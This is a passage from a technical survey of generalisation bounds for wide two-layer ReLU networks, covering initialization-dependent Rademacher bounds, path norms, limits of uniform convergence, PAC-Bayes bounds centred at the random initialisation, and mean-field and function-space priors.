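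*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir, 2023) proves a bound without the logarithms, which contains neither m nor d. The theorem requires an activation whose slope changes by at most μ times the change in its input. The bound also multiplies the movement by 1 + ‖W(0)‖_σ. With Gaussian weights at d = 1,024 and m = 2^18, this factor is about 2.5 for variance 2/m and about 25 for variance 2/d.

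ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so the theorem does not cover it, and smoothing the corner does not help much. A smooth function that stays within τ of ReLU needs a smoothness constant μ of order 1/τ. The errors of the m neurons can add up to τ Σ_j |v_j|, which may be as large as τ√m ‖V‖_F. Keeping this small requires τ of order 1/√m, so μ grows like √m and the bound depends on the width again.

Magen and Shamir also show that some dependence on ‖W(0)‖_σ is unavoidable. If the activation is the identity, W = W(0), and V has length at most 1, the network is a linear predictor whose weight vector can be as long as ‖W(0)‖_σ. Learning such predictors to accuracy ε takes on the order of ‖W(0)‖_σ²/ε² examples.

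### The path norm and the splitting of neurons

The bound by Lei and Xie covers ReLU and keeps only a logarithm of the width. It measures movement by the path norm with a reference matrix,

P(W,V) = Σ_j |v_j| ‖w_j − w_j(0)‖,

which is never larger than ‖V‖_F ‖W − W(0)‖_F, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

When W(0) = 0, the path norm is a natural measure by a classical argument. ReLU(w · x) equals ‖w‖ times ReLU(ŵ · x), where ŵ has length 1, so the network is a weighted sum of unit-length neurons, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most P. The best such sum puts all its weight on the single neuron that best matches the random signs, so the bound does not depend on the number of neurons. Rescaling to unit length fails when W(0) is non-zero, because ReLU(w · x) − ReLU(w(0) · x) is not proportional to the distance moved.

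Lei and Xie still divide by the distance, but only for neurons that moved far enough to make this safe. Let d_j be the distance neuron j moved, let Δ_j be the resulting change in its output before multiplication by v_j, and let a be a threshold.

For neurons with d_j ≤ a, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality over all m neurons bounds the complexity by √(5m) · a R_V/√n. This bound has an unwanted factor of √m, but a can be small.

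For neurons with d_j > a, v_j Δ_j equals v_j d_j times Δ_j/d_j. The numbers |v_j| d_j add up to at most P, so the sum is at most P times the largest correlation of any single Δ_j/d_j with the random signs. To bound this correlation, the proof sorts the possible distances into shells, each reaching twice as far out as the one before. Distances within a shell differ by at most a factor of 2, so each shell has complexity at most 2/√n. There are about log₂√m shells, m starting vectors and two signs, so the proof takes a maximum over roughly 2m log₂√m classes. The largest correlation in each class stays close to its mean, so the maximum exceeds the largest mean only by a term that grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of classes.

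Setting a = P/(√m R_V) turns the first contribution into √5 P/√n, and m survives only inside the logarithm. For a single output and unit inputs, the result is

R_S ≤ R_V √(S/n) + P · (2 + √5 + c_m √τ)/√n.

P here is the largest path norm in the class, and τ is the largest eigenvalue of the average of x_i x_iᵀ, which lies between 1/d and 1. The factor c_m is

2√2 · (1 + 1/(2 ln 2m)) · √(ln(2mK)), where K is log₂(2R_W R_V √m/P) rounded up

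and R_W is the largest allowed ‖W − W(0)‖_F. (The theorem has 3 + √5 in place of 2 + √5, but the proof and the experiments use the smaller number.) If P takes its largest value, R_W R_V, then c_m rises from about 7.8 at m = 2^6 to about 11.6 at m = 2^18.

To cover norms measured after training, the proof applies the bound at every whole-number radius, as Arora and colleagues did, but for ‖W − W(0)‖_F, ‖V‖_F and P at once. It allots a failure probability of δ/(r(r+1)r′(r′+1)r″(r″+1)) to the radii r, r′ and r″, and these add up to δ. Rounding up adds at most 1 to each norm. For the bounded loss of the first section, this gives

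L_D − L_S ≤ 2(‖V‖_F + 1)√(S/n) + 2(P + 1)(2 + √5 + c√τ)/√n + 3√(ln(A/δ)/(2n)),

where c is the factor c_m at the enlarged radii and A is a polynomial in the three norms.

In lazy training, the path norm P may be only slightly smaller than the product of Frobenius norms. Lei and Xie give an example in which P is √m times smaller, but there all output weights are equal and only one neuron moves. In lazy training, the gradient with respect to w_j is proportional to v_j, so the neurons with the largest output weights move furthest, which nearly gives equality in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If all neurons move equally and the output weights are Gaussian, P is about 0.8 of the product. Most of the gain over earlier bounds must then come from removing the √m factor.

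In the table, each entry gets multiplied by 1/√n, and constants and other logarithms are left out.

| Source | Activation | Part from the starting weights | Part from the movement | Explicit width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | Bounded slope | ‖W‖_σ ‖V − V(0)‖_F | ‖V‖_F ‖W − W(0)‖_{1,2} | Up to √m, through the (1,2)-norm |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | ReLU | ‖V‖_F ‖W(0)‖_σ | ‖V‖_F ‖W − W(0)‖_F | Extra term √m |
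| Daniely and Granot | Bounded slope | ‖V‖_F ‖W(0)‖_σ | ‖V‖_F ‖W − W(0)‖_F | Logarithm |
| Magen and Shamir | Smooth | ‖V‖_F ‖W(0)‖_σ | (1 + μ)(1 + ‖W(0)‖_σ) ‖V‖_F ‖W − W(0)‖_F | None |
| Lei and Xie | Bounded slope | ‖V‖_F √S | P(W,V) | Logarithm |

### How tight the bound is

Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound for ReLU networks. Let r_0 be the length of the shortest starting vector w_j(0). If R_W ≥ r_0, the complexity of the class with ‖W − W(0)‖_F ≤ R_W and ‖V‖_F ≤ R_V is at least

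(R_W − r_0) R_V/(4√2 · √n) + R_V √S/(2√2 · √n).

The first term comes from putting all the output weight on the neuron with the shortest starting vector and letting that neuron's weight vector be any vector of length at most R_W − r_0. This gives a class of single ReLU neurons, whose complexity is at least half that of a linear class because t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). The second term comes from keeping the hidden layer at its starting value and varying V.

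The random-feature term can therefore shrink by at most a constant factor for this class. The movement terms match up to a logarithm when R_W is much larger than r_0 and the class allows the full product R_W R_V. At m = 2^18, the two movement terms differ by a factor of roughly 26 to 90, depending on τ.

Whether R_W ≥ r_0 holds depends on the initial scale. A Gaussian row has length close to κ√d. With d = 1,024 and 2^18 rows, the shortest row has length about 1.3 for variance 2/d and about 0.08 for variance 2/m. If the whole hidden layer moves less than that, the lower bound does not cover the movement term. In wide networks with fixed κ, the frozen-gate calculation covers this case. Spreading R_V evenly over the neurons and moving their weights with almost all gates fixed gives a complexity of at least about R_W R_V/(2√n).

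### Putting in the Gaussian law

Nothing so far assumed that W(0) is Gaussian, only that it is independent of the data. The Gaussian law determines the size of S. Each ReLU(w_j(0) · x) has mean square κ²/2, so S is close to mκ²/2, and the random-feature term becomes

‖V‖_F √(S/n) ≈ ‖V‖_F κ √(m/(2n)).

With variance 2/d this is ‖V‖_F √(m/(nd)), which grows with width. With variance 2/m it is ‖V‖_F/√n, which does not grow with width if ‖V‖_F stays the same as m changes.

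That proviso matters, because the He rule also sets the scale of the output layer. The fan-in rule gives the output weights variance 2/m and makes ‖V‖_F about √2 at every width. Each hidden neuron has only one outgoing connection, so the fan-out rule gives the output weights variance 2 and makes ‖V‖_F about √(2m). Applying fan-out to both layers therefore does not remove the width from the bound. At n = 13,007, d = 1,024 and m = 2^18, with the output layer at its starting size:

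| Hidden variance | Output variance | ‖V‖_F | √S | ‖V‖_F √(S/n) | First term of the full bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/d (fan-in) | 2/m (fan-in) | 1.41 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 2/m (fan-out) | 2 (fan-out) | 724 | 1 | 6.3 | 12.7 |
| 2/m (fan-out) | 2/m (fan-in) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.042 |

The last column is 2(‖V‖_F + 1)√(S/n). In the first row, rounding ‖V‖_F up by 1 accounts for 0.28 of the 0.68, and a finer grid of radii would remove most of that 0.28.

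Lei and Xie report only that they started both layers from the "Kaiming Gaussian" distribution (He initialisation). The second row is ruled out unless training shrank the output layer drastically, because it would make the bound far larger than 1 and they report values below 1. Under the first row, the bound for a network that has not moved is already between 0.81 and 1.0, depending on τ, which leaves hardly any room for training to increase it before it reaches 1. They also say their plot of ‖V‖_F √(S/n) supports the claim that this part of the bound does not grow with m, but under the first row it would grow 64-fold between m = 2^6 and m = 2^18. Only the third row fits all of these results. However, they used PyTorch, whose He initialiser by default gives the weights of a standard m × d hidden layer variance 2/d, as in the first row.

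The data-dependent S improves on the spectral norm in the earlier bounds. Under the Gaussian law, ‖W(0)‖_σ is about √2 (1 + √(d/m)) times √S, whatever κ is. For d = 1,024 this factor is about 7 at 64 neurons and 1.5 at 2^18. This agrees with Lei and Xie's comparison of the two quantities, in which the difference was large only for narrow networks.

The starting function still adds to the bound. Before training, P is zero and the true gap is only of order 1/√n, but the bound in the first row of the table is 0.68. This is because the class is defined by the hidden layer's distance from W(0) but the output layer's distance from the origin. If V were also measured from a reference V(0), the shifted-ball calculation would replace ‖V‖_F in the random-feature term with ‖V − V(0)‖_F. Lei and Xie chose the simpler form because Neyshabur and colleagues had found the two norms nearly equal in trained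 output layers.

### The experiments with a bound below 1

Lei and Xie evaluated the bound on two tasks, telling 1s from 7s in MNIST and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 task has 5,000 training images of each kind. The network widths ranged from 2^6 to 2^18 on MNIST and from 2^6 to 2^17 on CIFAR-10. They trained both layers with the logistic loss by stochastic gradient descent with momentum and batches of 256, and repeated each run with five random seeds. Training stopped when the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 epochs on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10.

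They computed the competing bounds with all constants except the smoothness parameter in Magen and Shamir's bound, which they dropped because ReLU has none. Only their own bound stayed below 1 in every setting, and it barely changed with width.

The choice of reference matrix has a large effect on the bound. The standard path norm, Σ_j |v_j| ‖w_j‖, measures from the origin. With the initialisation in the third row of the table, it starts at about 2√(2d/π) ≈ 51 at every width, which gives a bound of about 1.8 before training. With fan-in weights in both layers, it starts at about 820 at the largest width, which gives a bound of about 29. The path norm measured from W(0) starts at zero, and Lei and Xie found that it stayed much smaller than the standard one throughout.

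Even under the favourable third row, the full bound is below 1 at the largest MNIST width only if the trained path norm is below a limit between 2 and 10. The limit is 2 if the images all point in nearly the same direction (τ close to 1) and 10 if they spread evenly over all 1,024 dimensions. The networks must therefore have ended close to their starting weights.

Getting below 1 is a weak standard. The quantity being compared with 1 bounds the gap between test and training loss, so a guarantee on the error rate has to add the training loss, which also penalises correct predictions with y·f(x) below 1. A rule that always answers "1" is wrong on only 48% of the MNIST images, so a guarantee above 0.48 does not show that the network has learned anything. The stopping rule also makes the standard easier to meet, because training can end while the network still makes errors on its training set.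 The weights would have to move further to fit the remaining examples, and networks that fit everything are the ones whose good test error most needs explaining.

### How far trained weights move

The other measurements of distance come from longer training. Neyshabur and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (images of street numbers), at thirteen widths from 2^3 to 2^15. They stopped training when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01 or after 1,000 epochs. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 neurons were enough for zero training error.

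The Frobenius norm of the trained hidden layer eventually grew with width because of the random initialisation, while the distance ‖W − W(0)‖_F fell as width increased. Each neuron's trained weights were almost orthogonal to its initial weights in narrow networks and almost aligned with them in wide ones.

For each neuron, both the distance moved and the size of the outgoing weights shrank faster than 1/√m. Their product therefore shrinks faster than 1/m, so the sum of these products over all m neurons falls as the network widens. This sum is the path norm, apart from the number of outputs, so the movement term falls with width, as the test error does. The full bound of Neyshabur and colleagues also fell with width over this range, while every earlier norm-based bound they evaluated eventually rose. However, their bound was far too large to guarantee anything, because the capacity it implied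 exceeded the number of training examples.

The bound scales less favourably with n. If the path norm grows with the training set as fast as the distances that Nagarajan and Kolter measured in deeper networks, the movement term P/√n shrinks much more slowly than the other terms and eventually dominates them. Lei and Xie used only one sample size for each dataset, so their experiments do not test this.

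The distance from the starting matrix also depends on when training stops. The logistic loss still has a non-zero gradient after every example is classified correctly, so the weights keep moving. A network trained to a loss of 0.01 has moved further than one stopped at a training error of 10%, and comparisons of bounds across papers have to account for this.

### General Lipschitz maps rule out bounds free of size

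The bounds above are for networks that apply an activation to each neuron separately and then take a weighted sum. Magen and Shamir showed that, when the starting matrix is non-zero, these bounds cannot be extended to x ↦ f(Wx) for arbitrary Lipschitz f. A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a constant L times the change in its input. Such an extension would have been convenient because f could stand for all the later layers of a deep network.

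When W(0) = 0, the class has a guarantee that depends on neither width nor input dimension. If ‖W‖_F ≤ B, an accuracy of ε requires a number of examples exponential in L²B²/ε², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Scalar predictors f(w · x) with ‖w‖ ≤ B require only on the order of L²B²/ε² examples. When LB/ε = 10, ignoring constants, this is about 100 examples for scalar predictors and about e^100 for the matrix class. The upper bound holds because a matrix of Frobenius norm B has few large singular values, so a matrix of rank at most B²/ε² approximates its effect to within ε. The proof then covers all Lipschitz functions on a space of that dimension.

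When W(0) ≠ 0, no limit on the number of points holds for networks of every size. For every n and every ε up to ¼, Magen and Shamir construct a starting matrix of spectral norm 2√2 ε, a function f with L = 1, and n inputs of length at most 1. Networks whose weight matrix is within Frobenius distance 1 of the starting matrix can produce every pattern of labels on these inputs with margin ε. The networks have width 2n and input dimension n + 1, so the number of points can keep growing as the networks get larger.

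W(0) is essentially an identity matrix padded with zeros, so W(0)x_i identifies the input x_i. For each list y of n labels, a small change to W adds the same code for the whole list to the output on every input. The function f decodes i and y from the output and returns the i-th label in y. A change of bounded size is enough because a ball in n dimensions has room for 2^n points that are a constant distance apart. The starting matrix contributes only the index i, but f could not select the right label without it.

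The construction works equally well with a Gaussian W(0). A wide Gaussian matrix multiplies all distances between a few inputs by nearly the same factor, κ√m, so it also keeps n inputs apart, and if m ≥ 2n, at least n output directions are left over for the codes. The obstacle is that f can be chosen freely, and in this construction it combines all the neurons in a way designed for the n inputs.

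Lei and Xie's bound does not conflict with this result, because it covers networks whose output layer can only add up individual ReLU neurons. The result does limit extensions to deep networks, because a proof that described the later layers only by their Lipschitz constant could not give a size-independent bound around a random first layer. A proof of such a bound would need other information about those layers, such as their distance from initialisation.

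### When uniform convergence fails

All of these bounds use uniform convergence, so they limit the generalisation gap of every network in the class at once. The class may include networks that generalise badly and that training never produces. A smaller class would help, but Nagarajan and Kolter argued in a second 2019 paper, *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, that even the smallest useful class can be too large to give a meaningful bound.

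A linear example in the spirit of theirs shows the problem. Let each input consist of one signal coordinate, equal to ys for a label y = ±1, and D Gaussian noise coordinates z whose squares add up to about 1. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the logistic loss makes w proportional to Σ_i y_i x_i. Choose s so that ns² = ½, and let D = 100n. Up to the constant of proportionality, y times the prediction is then:

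- about 1.5 on a training input, made up of ½ from the signal and 1 from the input's own noise, which w has memorised;
- ½ on a fresh input, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so errors are extremely rare;
- about −½ on a training input whose noise has changed sign.

Reversing the noise in every training example gives a new sample that is exactly as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric, yet the classifier gets every example in it wrong. On this sample, the gap between test and training error is nearly 1 in size. A bound on the size of the gap that holds for every pairing of a typical sample with a classifier that training typically produces must therefore be close to 1, although the true gap after training is close to 0. Nagarajan and Kolter reported similar behaviour in a wide two-layer ReLU network that had learned to separate two concentric spheres.

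The objection shows that uniform convergence can fail, but not that it fails on every dataset. The bounds below 1 on the generalisation gap for MNIST and CIFAR-10 show that it can give some information about overparameterised networks trained on real images, at least when training stops early. Those bounds may still be far above the true gap. One possible reason, given by the objection, is that weights that memorise harmless noise increase the distance from W(0) without affecting new predictions.

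A second reply applies uniform convergence to a different predictor. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2020), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, bound the error of a learned classifier through a surrogate that behaves similarly on new data and belongs to a simpler class. In the linear example, the surrogate can be the learned classifier with its noise weights set to zero. Uniform convergence applies easily to this surrogate because it has only one remaining weight. The surrogate disagrees with the original on a fresh input only when the noise outweighs the signal, a five-standard-deviation event.

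Other arguments do not use uniform convergence. Magen and Shamir modified their construction so that f is convex, which required a width exponential in n. The class still fits every pattern of labels, so uniform convergence fails. But the loss is convex in W, and at any width one pass of stochastic gradient descent reaches a loss within BL/√n of that of the best matrix in the ball, where B is the radius around W(0). This works because each step uses an example that has not influenced the current weights, as in Cao and Gu's bound for deep ReLU networks.

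## The starting distribution as a prior

The bounds so far use the Gaussian law to control gates and norms, but they treat W(0) as a single known matrix. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds instead use distributions over weights. We fix a prior distribution P before seeing the data, then choose another distribution Q after training, usually that of the trained weights plus random noise. The guarantee applies to a stochastic network, which draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction.

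### The price of moving away from the prior

The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions,

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q.

It is zero when Q equals P, and its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Let q be the average training error rate under Q, and p the average test error rate. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use a version in which, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every Q satisfies

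q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1).

The left side is the KL divergence between two biased coins. When q is zero, it equals −ln(1 − p), so the test error is at most about 1 − exp(−KL/n). A KL of n/10 nats guarantees an error below about 10%, and guaranteeing an error below ½ requires a KL of less than 0.69 nats per example.

The proof rests on the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For any function g of the weights,

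average of g under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of exp(g) under P).

Let g be n times the coin divergence for the network with weights w. Since P does not depend on the data, a network drawn from P is a fixed classifier, and the average of exp(g) over random samples is at most of order √n. Markov's inequality then gives a bound that holds with high probability for the actual sample, and the formula extends it to Q by adding the KL divergence. The number of weights affects the bound only through that divergence.

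### Where to centre the prior

Suppose Q adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every entry of the trained matrix W, and P adds the same noise to a fixed matrix C. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖W − C‖_F² / (2σ²).

With C = 0 and σ = κ, the prior is the distribution that generated the starting weights. Even for an untrained network, the KL divergence between Q and this prior is ‖W(0)‖_F²/(2κ²) ≈ md/2, or half a nat per weight for any κ. At m = 2^18 and d = 1,024, this is 134 million nats, about 10,300 for each of the 13,007 images in Lei and Xie's experiment. A wider prior hardly helps, because with noise κ in Q the best prior variance is 2κ², which lowers the divergence only to ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats per weight.

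These nats are the information needed to specify which random matrix was drawn, and that information has nothing to do with the labels. Since W(0) does not depend on the data, we can set C = W(0). This removes them and leaves a KL term of ‖W − W(0)‖_F²/(2σ²), which is zero before training.

Dziugaite and Roy chose this centre because permuting the hidden neurons leaves the function unchanged, but a KL divergence between weight distributions treats the permuted networks as different. Random initialisation breaks this symmetry, and they expected training to keep it broken. However, they show that accounting for a finite set of symmetries can save at most the logarithm of their number. For permutations of 2^18 neurons, this limit is ln(m!) ≈ 3 million nats, about 2% of the 134 million. Most of the saving must therefore come from the short distance between W and W(0).

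### What keeps the noise small

A larger σ lowers the complexity term, but the bound then applies to a network with more noise in its weights. Under root-width scaling, this noise changes each output by a random amount with standard deviation about σ/√2, whatever the width. If the network fits labels of ±1 exactly, noise with σ = ½ reverses about 0.2% of its predictions, and noise with σ = 2 reverses about a quarter.

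The noise also flips some gates. The share flipped relative to initialisation is arctan(σ/κ)/π, which is 15% at σ = κ/2 and 25% at σ = κ. When σ is much larger than κ, the gates no longer depend on W(0), and only a linear function of x remains of what a lazily trained network learned. The usable noise is therefore limited by both the size of the labels and κ.

Small starting weights therefore increase the KL term for a given distance B from initialisation. With κ = 1 and σ = ½, the KL term is 2B² nats, so at n = 13,007 it stays below 0.69 nats per image up to B ≈ 67. With fan-in He weights and σ = κ = √(2/d), it is 256B² nats and the limit falls to B ≈ 6, before counting any errors the noise causes.

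In the first case, the complexity term 2B²/n is the square of Arora and colleagues' leading term, with B² in place of yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y. When their term is 0.5, this one is 0.25. The improvement comes from the nearly zero training error and applies only to the noisy network.

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, quote a bound that shows the trade-off by adding the KL term to the "expected sharpness", the average rise in training loss under the noise. Weights in a flat region of the loss allow a large σ, which improves the bound. In the experiments they review, this bound followed the true error when the data changed, but not when the network grew.

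### The first bounds below 1 on MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy built a two-class task from MNIST, the digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with one to three hidden layers of 300 to 1,200 neurons, starting from Gaussian weights with standard deviation 0.04, cut off at two standard deviations. After 20 epochs of stochastic gradient descent, the networks fitted the training set almost perfectly.

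They then ran a second optimisation, starting from the trained weights, to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound itself. It adjusted the variance of the prior, the centre of Q and a separate noise level for each weight, but kept the prior centred at the random initial weights. Separate noise levels help because some weights tolerate far more noise than others. A union bound over a grid of values accounts for the choice of prior variance.

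| Hidden layers | Weights and biases | KL (nats) | Bound on test error | Measured test error of the stochastic network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.161 | 0.034 |
| One of 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 0.179 | 0.035 |
| Two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.223 | 0.035 |
| Three of 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.201 | 0.032 |
| One of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 1.352 | 0.503 |

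For the smallest network, the KL divergence from the prior is about 0.011 nats per weight. At half a nat per weight, the total would be about 235,000 nats, or 4.3 per training image, and the bound on the error rate would be above 0.98. Doubling the width of the single hidden layer increased the KL divergence by only 16%.

For comparison, Dziugaite and Roy tracked an older Rademacher bound based on a path norm measured from the origin. The usual starting weights made it vacuous before training began, so they cut the starting standard deviation to 0.0001. The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first epoch.

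The PAC-Bayes values apply to the stochastic network, whose test error is about twice that of the trained network. The result shows that a large region of good networks surrounds the trained one, close to the random start. It does not fully explain why plain training works, because the second optimisation also moves the weights.

### Where these bounds stand now

Dziugaite and Roy's bounds on the error were 16% to 22%, while testing on held-out images gave them an upper limit of about 3%. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026), the best bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than estimates from a train/test split. Non-vacuous bounds also exist for compressed networks trained on large datasets, but Valle-Pérez and Louis call them very loose.

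*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that standard bounds over the weights of language models are often vacuous. It obtains non-vacuous bounds by putting the prior on prompts instead of weights. However, an uninformative prior over prompts can still make the bound vacuous when there are few examples.

Two recent papers try to reduce the complexity term itself. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) examines whether the freedom to rescale one layer of a ReLU network against the next can help. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) aims for bounds that do not depend on the number of weights, using priors that are distributions over distributions.

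### Comparing distributions of neurons

Another way to avoid paying per weight is to describe a wide network by the distribution of its neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks*, study

f(x) = (α/m) Σ_j v_j h(w_j · x),

where h is a smooth, bounded activation such as tanh and α is a scaling factor. All the weights start as standard Gaussians (κ = 1), so each pair (v_j, w_j) is a draw from one Gaussian distribution p₀. As m grows, the sum tends to α times an average over the current neuron distribution p.

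Consider all infinitely wide networks whose neuron distribution satisfies KL(p‖p₀) ≤ M. Chen and colleagues prove that, for M ≤ ½, the Rademacher complexity of this class is at most

2Gα √(M/n),

where G is the largest absolute value of h. At α = 1, the mean-field scaling, neither the width nor the input dimension appears.

The Donsker–Varadhan formula gives a short proof, and it also works for the ReLU network of the first section, with output signs ±1, a factor 1/m and a general κ. For random signs ε_i and any t > 0, the formula gives, for every p in the class,

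(t/n) Σ_i ε_i f(x_i) ≤ M + ln E exp( (t/n) Σ_i ε_i a ReLU(w · x_i) ),

where E averages over a neuron (a, w) from the starting distribution. Averaging over the ε_i first replaces the exponent by at most t² Σ_i (w · x_i)²/(2n²). For Gaussian w and unit-length inputs, the logarithm is then at most −½ ln(1 − t²κ²/n). Dividing by t and choosing t²κ²/n = M gives

R_S ≤ 1.7 κ √(M/n) for M ≤ ½.

With κ = 1, M = ½ and n = 13,007 this is about 0.01.

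A weight-space bound counts all m neurons separately, so the same change would add mM nats to its complexity term, or 131,000 at m = 2^18. The neuron-distribution bound avoids the factor m because a network scaled by 1/m averages over its neurons and is insensitive to the noise in any one of them. Under root-width scaling (α = √m) this advantage disappears, and the complexity depends on √(mM/n), which contains the full weight-space term mM.

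Because the initial distribution is Gaussian, shifting all of it by a distance s gives a penalty of M = s²/(2κ²) nats. For s = 1, this is ½ a nat at κ = 1, 256 nats at the fan-in value κ² = 2/1,024, and 5,000 nats at κ = 0.01. When s ≤ κ, the penalty's dependence on κ cancels the factor κ in the complexity, leaving 1.2 s/√n. For shifts much larger than κ, the same argument gives about s²/(2κ√n), which grows as κ shrinks.

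This result does not require stable gates, but it applies to a distribution of neurons. The neurons of a finite network form a discrete distribution, whose KL divergence from any Gaussian is infinite, so a finite network satisfies the bound only approximately.

### Noisy gradient descent keeps the KL divergence small

Ordinary gradient descent has no reason to limit this divergence. Chen and colleagues, like Tsipory and colleagues, add weight decay and Gaussian noise to training. In the limit of infinite width and small steps, training then minimises

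training loss + ν · KL(p‖p₀),

where ν is the strength of the noise. Up to a constant, the KL divergence is the average of ln p plus the average squared weight divided by 2κ². The noise accounts for the ln p part and spreads the neurons out, while the weight decay accounts for the squared weights and pulls them towards zero. For hidden weights that start at scale κ, the matching decay coefficient is ν/κ², so halving κ makes the pull four times as strong.

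They assume that some distribution p_true generates the labels exactly, as the average of v h(w · x). Let D be its χ²-divergence from p₀, the average under p₀ of (p_true/p₀ − 1)². For α at least √(nν), the network that minimises the objective has an error rate of at most

(8G + 1) √(D/n) + 6 √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The factor α cancels because, when α is large, only a fraction 1/α of the neurons need to follow p_true. Mixing this fraction with unchanged Gaussian neurons gives a distribution that fits the labels and lies within D/α² of the initial distribution.

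D can be very large. If the neurons of p_true follow a Gaussian centred at distance s from the origin, with the same spread κ as the starting distribution, then D = exp(s²/κ²) − 1, which is about 8,100 at s = 3κ. For tanh, whose values stay below 1, the bound then falls below 1 only with more than 650,000 examples.

Chen and colleagues also prove that training converges when α is large. The noise moves individual weights far from their starting values, but the distribution of neurons hardly changes, and the kernel depends only on that distribution. The proof uses Talagrand's inequality for Gaussian distributions, which limits how far mass must move to turn p into p₀ when their KL divergence is small. The proof assumes a smooth, bounded activation, which excludes ReLU.

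Later papers reuse the KL ball. *Particle Dual Averaging* (2020) applies the bound 2√(M/n) to another noisy training method. *Generalization of Scaled Deep ResNets in the Mean-Field Regime* (2024) extends the argument to deep networks with skip connections, and *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2024) uses it for targets that depend on a few directions of the input. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) shows that the hidden-layer distribution learned by noisy training defines a kernel adapted to the problem, whereas norm-based and compression bounds do not explain how training finds such structure.

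### Which functions a random network favours

A distribution over weights also defines a distribution over functions, which merges the many weight matrices that compute the same classifier. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that this merging cannot increase the KL divergence. A prior over functions therefore never gives a worse bound than the corresponding prior over weights, and it adds no penalty for identifying W(0).

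Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this distribution for a small ReLU network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. There are 2^128 possible functions. They drew up to 10 billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. According to a fitted curve, the full range of frequencies spanned 39 orders of magnitude. All the frequent functions were simple, meaning that a standard compression algorithm could shorten their output tables.

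Gaussian and uniform weights of several variances gave nearly the same frequencies. For a ReLU network without biases, the overall scale κ cannot matter, because multiplying every weight by a positive number does not change the sign of the output.

To turn this preference into a bound, let P(U) be the probability that a random network classifies all n training examples correctly. Suppose training picks a function from the prior, restricted to those that fit the data. Every such function is 1/P(U) times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is ln(1/P(U)) and the test error satisfies

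−ln(1 − p) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1).

If a random network computes the true function with probability P*, then P(U) is at least P* for every sample. The bound therefore shrinks like ln(1/P*)/n, regardless of the number of weights.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(U) from the infinite-width limit, in which the starting outputs on the training inputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance matrix K. The density of these outputs at a vector y is proportional to exp(−½ yᵀK⁻¹y). The term yᵀK⁻¹y has the same form as Arora and colleagues' label term, but uses the covariance of the starting function instead of the tangent kernel.

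They used 10,000 training images from each dataset and split the ten classes into two groups:

| Dataset | Convolutional network: error | Convolutional network: bound | Fully connected network: error | Fully connected network: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.023 | 0.134 | 0.031 | 0.169 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.071 | 0.175 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.320 | 0.485 | 0.341 | 0.518 |

The MNIST value of 0.134 corresponds to ln(1/P(U)) ≈ 1,430, so a random convolutional network would fit all 10,000 images with probability about 10^−620, compared with 10^−3010 if all labellings were equally likely.

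Valle-Pérez and Louis extended the tests to 19 architectures and five image datasets. The bound followed changes in the data and in the size of the training set, and captured many differences between architectures. They also proved a version of the bound that holds for almost every function drawn from the restricted prior, not only on average.

These numbers are estimates, not guarantees, because they rely on an approximation to P(U) and on the assumption that training samples evenly from the weights that fit the data. The bound also ignores the width and the optimiser, as its creators acknowledge. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes a case where this matters, in which researchers train a network on extra "attack" examples chosen to damage its test performance. The test error on the original task rises, but P(U) for the original training set does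 not change, so the bound does not reflect the higher error.

### Guessing weights until the data fit

One can test the assumption about training by replacing training with "guess and check", which draws weights from the starting distribution until a draw fits the data. If the resulting networks generalise as well as those trained by gradient descent, then the architecture and its starting distribution explain good test error and the training method matters little, which is the volume hypothesis.

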